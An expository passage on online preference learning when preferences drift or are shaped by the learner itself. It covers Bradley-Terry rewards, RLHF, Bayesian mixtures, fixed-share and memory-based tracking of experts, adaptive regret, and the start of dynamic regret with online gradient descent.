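# Learning from human preferences that drift or are shaped by the learning system itself

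## How a mixture of candidate preferences learns, and what it assumes

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their choices. In its simplest form, the program repeatedly shows a person two options and uses each choice to improve its prediction of the next. Streaming services use what they infer to order their front pages, and chatbot developers use it to adjust their models towards the replies people liked better. Most methods treat preferences as fixed, so that more answers always improve the estimate. But preferences change, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the program and sometimes because of what the program showed. Researchers study how much these changes worsen a learner's performance, which algorithms provably limit that loss, and whether those limits still hold when the learner's own output causes the changes.

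### From comparisons to rewards

People answer inconsistently even when their tastes are stable, so a learner needs some rule that links preferences to the probability of each answer. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. The model gives every option a number, its reward, and makes the chance of preferring option i to option j depend only on the difference between their rewards:

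P(i preferred to j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of ln 9, about 2.2, gives 0.9. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so answers can determine rewards only relative to one another.

The model is attractive because it needs few parameters. For 100 options, it covers all 4,950 pairs with 99 free parameters. It achieves this by making some strong assumptions, which Fang and colleagues set out. Because it places every option on a single scale, it cannot represent someone whose preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Statistical work with the model often assumes that the choice of which options to compare doesn't depend on their rewards. The plain model also treats rewards as fixed, though statisticians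 have built versions in which each reward is a function of time.

Its best-known use today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person compares pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and these comparisons replace the reward that the environment would normally supply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of replies and fit a reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single score for a reply. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its replies score highly. Fitting the reward model minimises the average of −ln σ(r(chosen)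 − r(rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the person's choice. RLHF is now part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### The mixture and its guarantee

The log loss of a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0.11 nats if that probability was 0.9, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. If the probability was zero, the loss is infinite.

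Suppose the learner begins with N candidates, each a fully specified guess about the person's preferences that assigns a probability to every possible answer. A candidate might be a table of Bradley-Terry rewards, but nothing below depends on that. Computer scientists call this set-up "prediction with expert advice", where the candidates are the experts. In the protocol used in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021), the learner finds out after every round how well each expert did, including those it had not relied on. In preference learning, a single answer is enough to score every candidate, because each had assigned that answer a probability.

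A Bayesian mixture gives each candidate k a starting weight w(k), called its prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, it predicts with the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. Once the answer is known, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the answer, then dividing all the weights by their total so they add up to 1 again.

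For example, a mixture might have two candidates, A and B, where A gives option 1 a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1. (In Bradley-Terry terms, the two options' rewards differ by ln 9 under both candidates, but option 1 has the higher reward under A and the lower one under B.) With equal weights, the mixture's first prediction for option 1 is 0.5. If the user picks option 1, A's weight rises to 0.9 and the next prediction rises to 0.82. A second pick of option 1 raises A's weight to almost 0.99.

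The guarantee for this procedure takes only a few lines to derive. The total that divides the weights in each round is exactly the probability Q that the mixture had given to the answer. After all the rounds, then, candidate k's weight is its prior weight, times the probability that it gave to the whole sequence of answers, divided by the product of all the Qs. Since the final weights add up to 1, that product must equal the prior-weighted sum over the candidates, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them:

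Q(all answers) = Σ w(k) · P(all answers | k) ≥ w(k) · P(all answers | k)

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends turns probabilities into losses and reverses the inequality:

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of candidate k + ln(1/w(k))

With equal prior weights on N candidates, the extra term is ln N, whichever candidate turns out best. This is the total for the whole run, so its average per round shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate. The term also grows very slowly with the number of candidates, from 6.9 nats for a thousand to 13.8 for a million.

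Static regret is the learner's loss minus that of the best single candidate, both measured on the sequence that actually occurred. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that this mixture's static regret is between zero and ln(1/w), where w is the best candidate's prior weight. It cannot be negative because the mixture averages the candidates' probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest member.

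The inequality holds for any sequence of answers, even from somebody trying to mislead the program, because the derivation is only algebra and assumes nothing about the user. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) points out that no algorithm can improve on ln N in the worst case. In the first round, any algorithm must give some candidate a weight of at most 1/N. If that candidate gave the actual answer probability 1 and all the others gave it zero, the algorithm loses at least ln N in that round, while the candidate loses nothing.

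### A user who changes halfway

So the mixture matches the best single candidate as closely as possible. How useful that is depends on how good that candidate is, and when a person changes their mind, even the best single candidate fits less well.

Suppose the user faces the same choice 200 times, behaving as candidate A describes for the first 100 rounds and as candidate B describes for the last 100. Each pick of option 1 moves the log odds between the candidates by ln 9 in A's favour, and each pick of option 2 moves them equally far in B's. During the first half, the average movement is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats a round. By round 100, candidate A leads by about 176 nats, or odds of roughly 10^76 to 1.

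In the second half, the evidence accumulates in the opposite direction at the same rate, so it takes about 100 rounds to cancel the lead. Chance in the answers can shift the crossing point by ten rounds or so. At round 150 the lead is still 88 nats, so the mixture gives option 1 a probability of almost exactly 0.9, even though the user now picks it one time in ten.

Suppose the answers match the expected proportions exactly, with 90 picks of option 1 in the first half and 10 in the second. The losses, in nats, are then as follows.

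| Predictor | Rounds 1–100 | Rounds 101–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 32.5 | 208.3 | 240.8 |
| B throughout | 208.3 | 32.5 | 240.8 |
| Mixture of A and B | 33.2 | 207.6 | 240.8 |
| Probability 0.5 in every round | 69.3 | 69.3 | 138.6 |
| A, then B | 32.5 | 32.5 | 65.0 |

The mixture's static regret is zero, the lowest possible value, but its regret against "A, then B" is 176 nats. It did about 100 nats worse than a predictor that gave even odds every time, regardless of the answers. The bound still holds, but its comparator, the best single candidate, has become a poor one.

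The shortfall and the recovery time both grow in proportion to the length of the segments. With 1,000 rounds on each side of the change, the shortfall is about 1,760 nats and recovery takes about 1,000 rounds, so the learner is slowest to relearn the users it has observed longest. A milder change causes a smaller shortfall, but recovery isn't much faster. If the user moves from picking option 1 nine times in ten to picking it six times in ten, and the mixture holds one candidate for each habit, the old candidate's lead after 100 rounds is only about 23 nats. But the contrary evidence arrives at just 0.31 nats a round, so the mixture needs some 73 rounds to favor the new candidate.

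Adding a third candidate that always gives 0.5 improves the score but doesn't solve the problem. The mixture's total log loss then cannot exceed 138.6 + ln 3, or about 139.7 nats, which is still more than 70 nats worse than "A, then B". The candidate that ends up with nearly all the weight also describes the user as indifferent between the options, which was not true in any of the 200 rounds. Pooling the answers and fitting one Bradley-Terry model to them leads to the same error. The user picked each option 100 times, so the fitted difference in reward is zero, even though the user had a strong preference in every round.

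Koolen and de Rooij identify the assumption behind this by rewriting the mixture as a prior over sequences of candidates, with one candidate for each round. The ordinary mixture is the special case that gives a prior probability of zero to every sequence naming more than one candidate, such as "A, then B", and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. The answers from the second half can only worsen A's overall record, which includes the 100 rounds in which A was right. Fixed-share weighting removes this restriction by moving a small part of every candidate's weight to the others after each round.

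The same lag appears in real data. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) predicted *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time with two simple models, one using the previous character and the other the previous two. The simpler model did better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits (some 28,000 nats). The richer model was better after that, but the mixture didn't begin to behave like it until about character 310,000, when the lead had run out. The ranking changed because the richer model has more to learn and so starts badly; Oscar Wilde's prose had not drifted. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about people's preferences, and van Erven and colleagues call the two models very crude. But it does show that the lag doesn't depend on a contrived reversal like the one from A to B.

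Systems in use also assume that preferences stay fixed. Matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films or products, assumes that the table of every user's rating of every item does not change over time. The usual contextual bandit algorithm, which picks items by trial and error, represents each user by a fixed vector. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives both as examples of an assumption that often fails. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticises current preference training methods for language models for counting old comparisons as heavily as new ones and treating any change between them as noise.

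### Outside drift and learner-induced shift

The user's preference in the example changed at round 100 for an unstated reason. If the choice was between a meat dish and a vegetarian one, the user may have changed preference on a doctor's advice. Or the program may have inferred that the user preferred option 1 and served it so often that the user tired of it. The 200 recorded answers could be identical in the two cases. Standard terminology does not distinguish them either. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza (2026) observes that most definitions of drift in data refer to a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, without identifying which part of the process that generates the data has changed.

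In preference learning, it matters a great deal why preferences change. Outside drift is change that would have happened whatever the learner did. Son and colleagues list new information, a different mix of people answering the questions, social influence and cultural trends as typical sources. Learner-induced shift is change caused by the learner's own outputs or actions. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives a simple model of this shift, in which a person's tastes and the items on offer are both vectors of length one. Recommending an item the person likes pulls the taste vector towards that item, in proportion to the liking, and recommending a disliked item pushes the vector away. Under this rule, a mild fondness for thrillers grows with every thriller shown, and the growth that the learner measures is an effect of its own recommendations.

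A person's preferences can drift on their own and be changed by the learner at the same time. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls roughly these two kinds of change "intrinsic drift" and "performative drift", and notes that one stream of data may contain both. Separating them requires knowing how the person would have changed without the learner, which nobody observes directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) approximates this by how preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random. The approximation is workable, but a random recommender also shows people items and so has some influence of its own. The problem also arises outside recommenders. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that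 existing techniques for aligning AI systems with human preferences assume those preferences are static, when interaction with the systems may itself be changing them.

The meaning of a regret figure also depends on what changed the user's preferences. If it was the doctor's advice, the user would have given the same 200 answers whatever the program had predicted or served, so "A, then B" would really have lost the 65 nats in the last row of the table. If it was the program's own servings, a different course of action would have produced different answers, so a comparison on the recorded answers no longer measures what the learner lost by not taking that course.

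## Fixed-share weighting for preferences that switch

The ordinary mixture adapted slowly after the user changed because B's weight had become vanishingly small. Fixed-share weighting keeps every weight from falling that far. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) introduced it in *Tracking the Best Expert* for sequences that divide into segments, each with its own best candidate. The learner isn't told where the segments begin or which candidate is best in each, and the goal is for it to lose only slightly more than a learner that is told both. The algorithm keeps one weight per candidate, as the ordinary mixture does, and adds one step to each round.

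### The algorithm

Every candidate starts with weight 1/N. The designer picks a switching rate α, usually a small number such as 0.01. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner predicts with the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities.
2. Once the answer arrives, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Call the result v(k) for candidate k.
3. It takes a fraction α of each candidate's weight and divides that equally among the other N − 1 candidates.

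The first two steps are the ordinary mixture. The third gives candidate k this weight for the next round:

new weight of k = (1 − α) · v(k) + α · (1 − v(k)) / (N − 1)

However badly a candidate has predicted, it therefore starts every round with a weight of at least α/(N − 1).

A second version divides the removed weight among all N candidates, including the one it came from, so the new weight is (1 − α) · v(k) + α/N. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (Lu and Zhang, 2019) gives the first version, and *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) uses the second. Robinson and Herbster point out that the two are equivalent once α is rescaled. With two candidates, a rate of 0.02 in the second version produces the same predictions as 0.01 in the first, because half of the weight removed from each candidate returns to it.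 Everything below uses the first version unless otherwise stated.

At α = 0, the algorithm is the ordinary mixture. At α = (N − 1)/N, it resets all the weights to 1/N after every round, so it learns nothing. Adamskiy and colleagues note that above this value, the sharing step would give larger weights to worse predictors.

### A mixture over switching sequences

The sharing step looks like a patch, but it follows from Bayes' rule once the hypotheses are sequences of candidates, with one candidate named for each round. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, derives it this way. All candidates are equally likely in the first round. In each later round, the sequence keeps its current candidate with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves to one of the others, each with probability α/(N − 1). A sequence with m segments in T rounds contains m − 1 switches and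 T − m rounds in which a switch could have happened but didn't, so its prior weight is

(1/N) · (α/(N − 1))^(m−1) · (1 − α)^(T−m)

"A, then B" now has a small positive prior weight, where the ordinary mixture gave it zero.

With two candidates and 200 rounds there are 2^200 sequences, about 1.6 × 10^60, which is too many to list. The learner can still compute the exact mixture because the chance of each move depends only on the current candidate. All sequences with A in round 57 have the same chances of having A or B in round 58, regardless of earlier rounds, so the learner can add up their weights and keep only the total. It needs just N totals, one for each candidate, and these are the fixed-share weights. Step 2 updates them for the latest answer, and step 3 moves weight between them according to the prior.

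This procedure is the forward algorithm for a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random from one step to the next and determines the probabilities of what an observer sees. Here the unseen state is the candidate that currently describes the user. With N candidates, the algorithm takes about N² operations a round if the probabilities of moving between states are arbitrary. Fixed-share divides the surrendered weight equally, so the number of operations grows only in proportion to N.

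The guarantee holds however the user's answers came about, so the model need not be true of the user. The prior only sets how the learner divides its weight among sequences of candidates. Koolen (2011), in *Combining strategies efficiently*, warns against reading the prior as a belief about some real sequence, since candidates predict the answers but don't produce them.

### The bound, term by term

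Tracking regret is the learner's loss minus that of the best sequence of candidates with a limited number of switches. Static regret is the special case with no switches. The argument for the ordinary mixture carries over, with sequences in place of single candidates, so the extra loss is at most minus the logarithm of a sequence's prior weight. For every sequence with m segments, that gives:

learner's loss − sequence's loss ≤ ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

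The first term, ln N, arises because the learner doesn't know at the start which candidate fits, and the ordinary mixture has the same term. Each switch then adds ln(N − 1), because the learner doesn't know which candidate comes next, plus ln(1/α), because the prior made a switch in that particular round unlikely. Each round without a switch adds ln(1/(1 − α)), which is close to α when α is small, because some weight stays on the other candidates in case the user changes, leaving less for the current best one.

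The inequality holds for all sequences at once, so nobody has to choose the number of segments in advance. A sequence with more switches may fit the answers better, but the bound on the learner's distance from it is larger.

### The halfway change again

In the earlier example, the user followed candidate A for 100 rounds and candidate B for the next 100. Suppose α is 0.01. After a run of answers that favor A, B still starts each round with about 1.1% of the weight, of which 1% comes from the sharing step and the rest is left over from the previous round. If the user then picks option 2 five times in a row, the weights change as follows:

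| Round | B's weight before the answer | Probability given to option 2 | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 2.22 |
| 102 | 0.101 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 103 | 0.502 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 104 | 0.893 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 105 | 0.977 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

After two answers the candidates have equal weight, and after a third B leads by about eight to one. A stray pick of option 1 in these rounds delays the recovery by a round or two. Over the five rounds, the learner loses 4.4 nats more than B alone would have, close to the switching penalty of ln(1/α) ≈ 4.6 nats.

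For the whole run, N and m are both 2 and T is 200, so the bound is 0.69 + 0 + 4.61 + 1.99, or about 7.3 nats. The second term is zero because, with two candidates, there is only one to switch to. The ordinary mixture's shortfall was 176 nats. Fixed-share's total loss is at most 72.3 nats, a little more than half the loss from giving even odds every time. Setting α to 1/199, which matches one switch in 199 opportunities, lowers the bound on the shortfall to 7.0 nats.

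The learner also no longer adapts most slowly to the users it has the most data on. With 1,000 rounds on each side of the change and α still at 0.01, B again holds about 1% of the weight and again needs about three rounds to catch up. The bound rises to 25.4 nats, and nearly all of the increase comes from the amount added for each extra round. Setting α = 1/1999 lowers the bound to 9.3 nats, compared with about 1,760 for the ordinary mixture. Fixed share also speeds up adaptation to milder changes. With α = 0.01, the old candidate's lead can never exceed ln 99, or 4.6 nats. If the user goes from picking option 1 nine times in ten to picking it six times in ten, the new answers cancel that lead in about 15 rounds on average, instead of 73.

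Fixed-share's static regret in the 200-round example is about −169 nats, because it did much better than either candidate alone. Static regret never exceeds tracking regret, since the best sequence of candidates does at least as well as the best single one. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026), in which a learned policy controls the sharing, rightly calls static regret too coarse for changing conditions. But it also suggests that a learner that follows changes well may still have large static regret, which is impossible if the learner's tracking regret is small.

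### Choosing the switching rate

The bound depends on α, and a poor choice of α can make it much looser. For the same example, with one switch in 200 rounds, the terms are as follows.

| α | Cost of the switch, ln(1/α) | Cost of the 198 rounds without one | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| 1/199 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
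| 0.1 | 2.3 | 20.9 | 23.9 |

For a user who rarely changes, setting the switching rate α too low is much safer than setting it too high. A rate 5,000 times too low roughly doubles the bound, while one 20 times too high more than triples it. For a user who keeps changing at a steady pace, an error in either direction adds a penalty in every round on average, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the length of the run. Koolen and de Rooij list this as a drawback of fixed-share.

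The rate that minimises the bound is (m − 1)/(T − 1), the fraction of opportunities at which the comparison sequence switches. At that rate, the timing of the switches adds at most ln((T − 1)/(m − 1)) + 1 nats per switch to the bound. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and 10 switches, the whole bound is about 155 nats, or less than 0.02 nats a round.

Nobody knows the number of switches in advance. Some recent work, such as *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025), which adds a privacy requirement to the problem, assumes the learner knows the maximum number before the first round. Bousquet instead treats α as unknown and averages over its possible values. His algorithm keeps a separate weight for each combination of current candidate and number of switches so far. For sequences that have switched k times in t rounds, it sets the probability of a switch next to (k + ½)/t, which is close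 to the observed frequency. This adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln(T − 1) to the bound at the best fixed α. In the example, that is 3.3 nats, for a total of about 10.3.

The drawback is computing time, since the number of weights grows every round and total work grows with the square of T. A faster option is to run fixed-share at several rates and weight the copies by how well they predict. Koolen describes a version by Monteleoni and Jaakkola that needs only about √T rates, though the designer has to know T beforehand. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) uses a grid of rates for an investor who must decide whether to follow an outside forecast, reverse it or play safe. Its bound depends on the best rate in the grid and includes an overhead for running all of them.

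Koolen and de Rooij also consider letting α fall over time on a set schedule, which needs neither extra weights nor tuning. With α = 1/t in round t, Adamskiy and colleagues bound the tracking regret by ln N + (m − 1) ln(N − 1) + m ln T, or 11.3 nats in the example. If α falls faster, as 1/t², the loss for a user who never changes is less than one nat higher than under the ordinary mixture, but recovery from late changes is slower. If a user behaves like A for 10,000 rounds and then switches to behaving like B, B's weight at the switch is about one in ten thousand under the first schedule, which takes about five rounds to overcome. Under the second it is about one in a hundred million, which takes ten or eleven. The ordinary mixture would need 10,000 rounds. Both schedules suit people whose tastes settle down, but a person's tastes may be as likely to change in their tenth year with a service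 as in their first.

Changes may also come in clusters, for example when somebody moves abroad and several habits change at once. Fixed-share gives a switch the same probability whether the last one was yesterday or a year ago. Koolen's run-length model instead puts a prior on the time between switches, so it can give a switch a higher probability soon after the last one. In general, its running time again grows with the square of the number of rounds.

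### Variable share and other losses

Herbster and Warmuth's paper contains a second algorithm, variable share, for losses that never exceed one per round. A candidate gives up more weight in rounds where its loss is higher, and none in rounds where its loss is zero. As a result, the extra loss over the best sequence of candidates no longer depends on the length of the run but on that sequence's total loss, which may be far smaller.

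Variable share does little for the preference learner considered so far. Koolen notes that the motivation for variable share applies only to losses other than log loss. Log loss has no upper limit, and when people answer inconsistently, even the right candidate incurs some loss in every round. Candidate A loses about 0.33 nats a round on average even while it describes the user perfectly, so the best sequence's total loss still grows with the length of the run.

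The guarantee for fixed-share also depends on the kind of loss. The bound above carries over, up to constants, to mixable losses, which include log loss and squared error. For these losses, a learner can combine the candidates' predictions into one prediction about as efficiently as under log loss. The guarantees are weaker for losses that are only bounded, such as one point for every film the user abandons. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives bounds of order m log(NT) for mixable losses and √(Tm log(NT)) for bounded ones. For bounded losses, Lu and Zhang give √(Tm log(NT/m)), which they say cannot be improved in general. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 rounds and 11 segments, this is about 1,230, before a constant factor. So a learner scored on abandoned films could make an avoidable mistake about once every eight rounds and still satisfy the bound. Lu and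 Zhang also prove smaller bounds for data where the best sequence has small losses or where every candidate's loss changes slowly.

### Preferences that return

People often go back to something they liked before. A household may want thrillers on weekdays and cartoons at weekends. Fixed-share's regret bound includes a ln(N − 1) term for each of these switches, as if the next preference could be any of the other N − 1 candidates in the pool. Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could do better when the user switches k times but only among m candidates, with m much smaller than k.

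When preferences switch among a small pool, the size of the full pool can in principle add to the regret once for each distinct preference instead of once for each switch. Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, split the unavoidable regret under log loss into roughly m ln(N/m) for finding the small pool of m preferences among N candidates, k ln m for choosing within it at k switches, and k ln(T/k) for locating those switches over T rounds. Freund showed that giving equal prior weight to every permitted sequence comes close to this regret, but the computation takes exponential time.

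Bousquet and Warmuth published the first efficient solution in 2002, called "mixing past posteriors". As Robinson and Herbster explain, the learner keeps a fraction 1 − α of the updated weights after each answer, as in fixed-share. It fills the remaining α with an average of the weights from earlier rounds, where fixed-share would use equal weights. Suppose a candidate held nearly all the weight for 100 of the past 1,000 rounds and then lost it. With α = 0.01, the average gives it about 0.001 of the weight, while fixed-share would give it about 0.00001 in a pool of 1,000 candidates. When the old preference returns, it therefore starts with about 100 times as much weight, which saves 4.6 nats each time.

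Averaging all past rounds equally takes little computation, but Bousquet and Warmuth proved a better bound for an average that favors recent rounds. Computing that average exactly requires storing every past set of weights. Robinson and Herbster's algorithm stores just one extra number per candidate, a slow-moving memory of its past weight. After each round, the memory moves a small fraction θ of the way towards the candidate's current weight, and the sharing step distributes weight in proportion to memory. With θ = 0 the memory never changes and the algorithm is fixed-share. Robinson and Herbster found that their algorithm makes the same predictions as a 2012 algorithm based on "partition specialists", each of which follows one candidate in some rounds and abstains in the others, so they had proved a better bound for a known algorithm. They also give a variant that sets a minimum for each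 weight instead of sharing. It moves less weight per round, which suits investors who pay to trade.

Earlier bounds included a term of about ln(T/k) twice for every switch, once for the specialist that stops and once for the specialist that starts. Robinson and Herbster's bound includes the second term only when a switch returns to an earlier preference. The table shows the values of the published bounds for 10,000 rounds with 50 switches among three preferences, with each method using the best settings for that case.

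| Method | Bound with 1,000 candidates | Bound with 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-share | 667 | 1,019 |
| Mixing past posteriors, favoring recent rounds (2002) | 751 | 772 |
| Partition specialists (2012) | 684 | 704 |
| Robinson and Herbster (2021) | 673 | 694 |
| All permitted sequences, in exponential time | 367 | 387 |

With a million candidates, memory lowers the upper bound on loss by about a third. With a thousand, it gives no better guarantee than fixed-share, even though this user returns to an old preference 48 times. Each return adds about 7.0 nats to the 2021 bound, while a switch to any of the other 999 candidates adds 6.9 nats to the fixed-share bound for specifying the candidate. Memory improves the guarantee when the pool is large relative to the typical gap between visits to the same preference. Actual losses could be lower than these bounds for any of the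 methods. Robinson and Herbster cite earlier work in which memory improved results in practice, and mention intrusion detection as an application, but that is quite different from learning human preferences.

There can easily be more than a million candidates. If a candidate is a set of weights on 20 features of a film, and each weight can take ten values, there are 10^20 candidates. Assos and colleagues study the limiting case, in which the learner may choose any point in a continuous d-dimensional space. For a class of curved losses (which includes the Bradley-Terry log loss when rewards are bounded), running the 2002 algorithm on a fine grid gives a regret of order md + k, ignoring logarithms, but the grid can contain exponentially many points. The efficient methods they analyse relearn the preference after every switch, and their regret is of order dk.

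Assos and colleagues then prove that no efficient algorithm can close this gap entirely if a conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden structure in random networks holds. Even when the user alternates between only two preferences, some sequences force any efficient algorithm to incur regret of nearly k√d, so the best rate such algorithms can achieve lies between k√d and kd. These sequences are artificial, so the result doesn't rule out efficient algorithms that do better on the patterns people actually show. But for detailed models of preference, probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret in general when users return to earlier preferences.

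### Low regret on every interval

Tracking regret compares the learner's loss over a whole run with that of a sequence of candidates, one for each segment of the run. A user who has just changed their mind might care more about how the learner has done since the change. The regret on an interval is the learner's loss over those rounds minus the loss of the best single candidate for them. A learner has low adaptive regret if this difference is small on every interval.

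One natural way to pursue this goal is to add a virtual copy of each candidate for every possible starting round. Each copy stays out of the mixture until its round and then predicts as the candidate does, so for any interval, some copy begins when the interval does. Another is to start a new ordinary mixture in every round that doesn't use earlier answers, and to weight these mixtures by how well they predict. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that both methods make the same predictions as fixed-share with a switching rate that varies over time, so the learner needs only N weights instead of a growing collection of predictors. Restarting with the usual weights corresponds to a rate of (N − 1)/(Nt), which is almost the 1/t schedule.

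They also work out the exact worst case. For an interval from round t₁ to t₂ that doesn't begin at the first round, fixed-share with a constant rate has a worst-case regret of

ln(N − 1) + ln(1/α) + (t₂ − t₁) ln(1/(1 − α))

In the halfway example with α = 0.01, this is 5.6 nats for rounds 101 to 200. The corresponding figure for rounds 1 to 100, where the start contributes ln 2, is 1.7 nats. They add up to the 7.3 nats of the tracking bound. The same addition works for any division into segments, so fixed-share can follow a changing user because it can compete with any candidate over any stretch of time.

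Adamskiy and colleagues also show that fixed-share is optimal for this purpose. Whatever worst-case guarantees an algorithm has across all intervals, fixed-share with some schedule of rates has guarantees at least as good on every one of them. This is because any candidate might become the right one from the next round onwards. To guarantee a limited loss in that round, an algorithm must keep a minimum weight on every candidate, which leaves less weight for the one that is currently right. Every algorithm with such guarantees incurs this extra loss, and fixed-share incurs exactly the minimum. Abandoning all guarantees for the early rounds, such as the first month, would improve the later guarantees by at most a constant.

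The optimality result concerns worst cases in which candidates give zero probability to answers that then occur, which candidates like A and B never do. Adamskiy and colleagues prove it for log loss and closely related settings, and leave the lower bounds for other mixable losses as an open problem. The result is consistent with the gains from memory, which appear only when one adds up the regret over several periods with the same preference, because regret on a single interval doesn't show whether the user has held that preference before.

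### What fixed-share needs

The bound compares the learner with sequences of candidates in the pool, so it is only as useful as the best of those sequences. If a user develops a taste that no candidate describes, fixed-share will quickly settle on the best available substitute. Going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 6.9 nats of regret at the start and 6.9 at each switch, but it multiplies the computation by a thousand.

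A smaller pool might be enough if the candidates could learn, for instance by refitting their rewards after each answer. Koolen and van Erven consider which answers such candidates should learn from. If a candidate fits all the answers so far, then after a change its rewards still reflect an average of the old preference and the new one. In their demonstration on artificial data, with ten segments of 100 outcomes each, a learning predictor did far better when it learned only from the segment it was predicting. One remedy is to start a new copy of every candidate in every round, but total computation then grows with the square of the number of rounds. Koolen and van Erven avoid most or all of that slowdown, but only for candidates that are themselves hidden Markov models.

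Fixed-share also needs feedback on every candidate in every round. When all the candidates predict the user's answer to the same question, that one answer scores them all. But if each candidate recommends its own film and the user watches only one, the learner gets no feedback on the others. Even with predictions, if A and B agree about which of two options the user will choose, the user's choice shifts no weight between them, while the sharing step still moves their weights closer together. With two candidates and α = 0.01, it takes only 34 such rounds to halve the distance between their weights and an even split.

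The last requirement is that switches are rare. In the example, a learner that always used the right candidate would lose 0.33 nats a round, while one giving even odds would lose 0.69, so tracking can gain at most 0.37 nats a round. If the user reverses every eight rounds or so, the penalty terms in the bound cancel that entire gain, even at the best α. With 1,000 candidates in the pool, this happens at about one switch every 31 rounds. Gradual drift, such as a taste that strengthens slightly each week, causes the same problem. A sequence of candidates with few switches soon stops matching the user's taste, and one that continues to match it must switch so often that the bound is nearly worthless, even though each switch is to a very similar candidate.

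## Gradual drift and learning from chosen comparisons

When a taste changes gradually, measuring how far it moves makes more sense than counting switches. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced this way of judging a learner and gave a guarantee for one of the simplest learning rules.

### Dynamic regret and path length

In each round t, the learner now holds a point x_t, such as a vector of rewards, anywhere in a bounded region and incurs a loss f_t(x_t). The loss must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. The Bradley-Terry log loss is convex in the rewards.

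Dynamic regret is the learner's loss minus that of a comparator u that may change in every round. Path length is the total distance that the comparator moves:

dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

P = Σ ‖u_t − u_(t−1)‖

If the comparator never moves, P is zero and dynamic regret equals static regret. Any useful guarantee has to grow with P, because no learner can ensure low regret against a comparator that can move arbitrarily in every round. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger than static ones.

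*Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) explains that the best point in each round is a poor standard for judging the learner when answers are noisy. If a user picks option 1 nine times in ten, the best point for any single answer is the one that makes that answer as likely as possible. The comparator would then jump to the opposite extreme at about every tenth answer, and even a learner that knew the user perfectly would have large regret against it. Zinkevich's guarantee covers every sequence of comparators at once, including the smooth one that follows the user's actual taste and has a short path.

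### Steps of constant size

The learning rule is online gradient descent. After each round, the learner moves its point a small step in the direction that would have lowered the loss fastest:

x_(t+1) = x_t − η · ∇f_t(x_t)

If the update takes the point outside the permitted region, the learner moves it back to the nearest point inside. With two options, only the difference d between their rewards matters, and the rule becomes d ← d + η(y − σ(d)), where y is 1 if the user picked option 1 and 0 otherwise. The more surprising the answer, the more the estimate moves. With η = 0.1 and a predicted probability of 0.9 that the user picks option 1, a pick of option 1 raises d by 0.01 and a pick of option 2 lowers it by 0.09.

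When the target stands still, a learner does well to shrink its steps over time, so that the noise in the answers averages out. But a learner whose steps have shrunk almost to nothing can't follow a user who later drifts. Constant steps leave some permanent jitter in the estimate, and in return the learner can always move. Zinkevich's bound, as Zhang and colleagues restate it, is

dynamic regret ≤ 7D²/(4η) + D·P/η + η·T·G²/2

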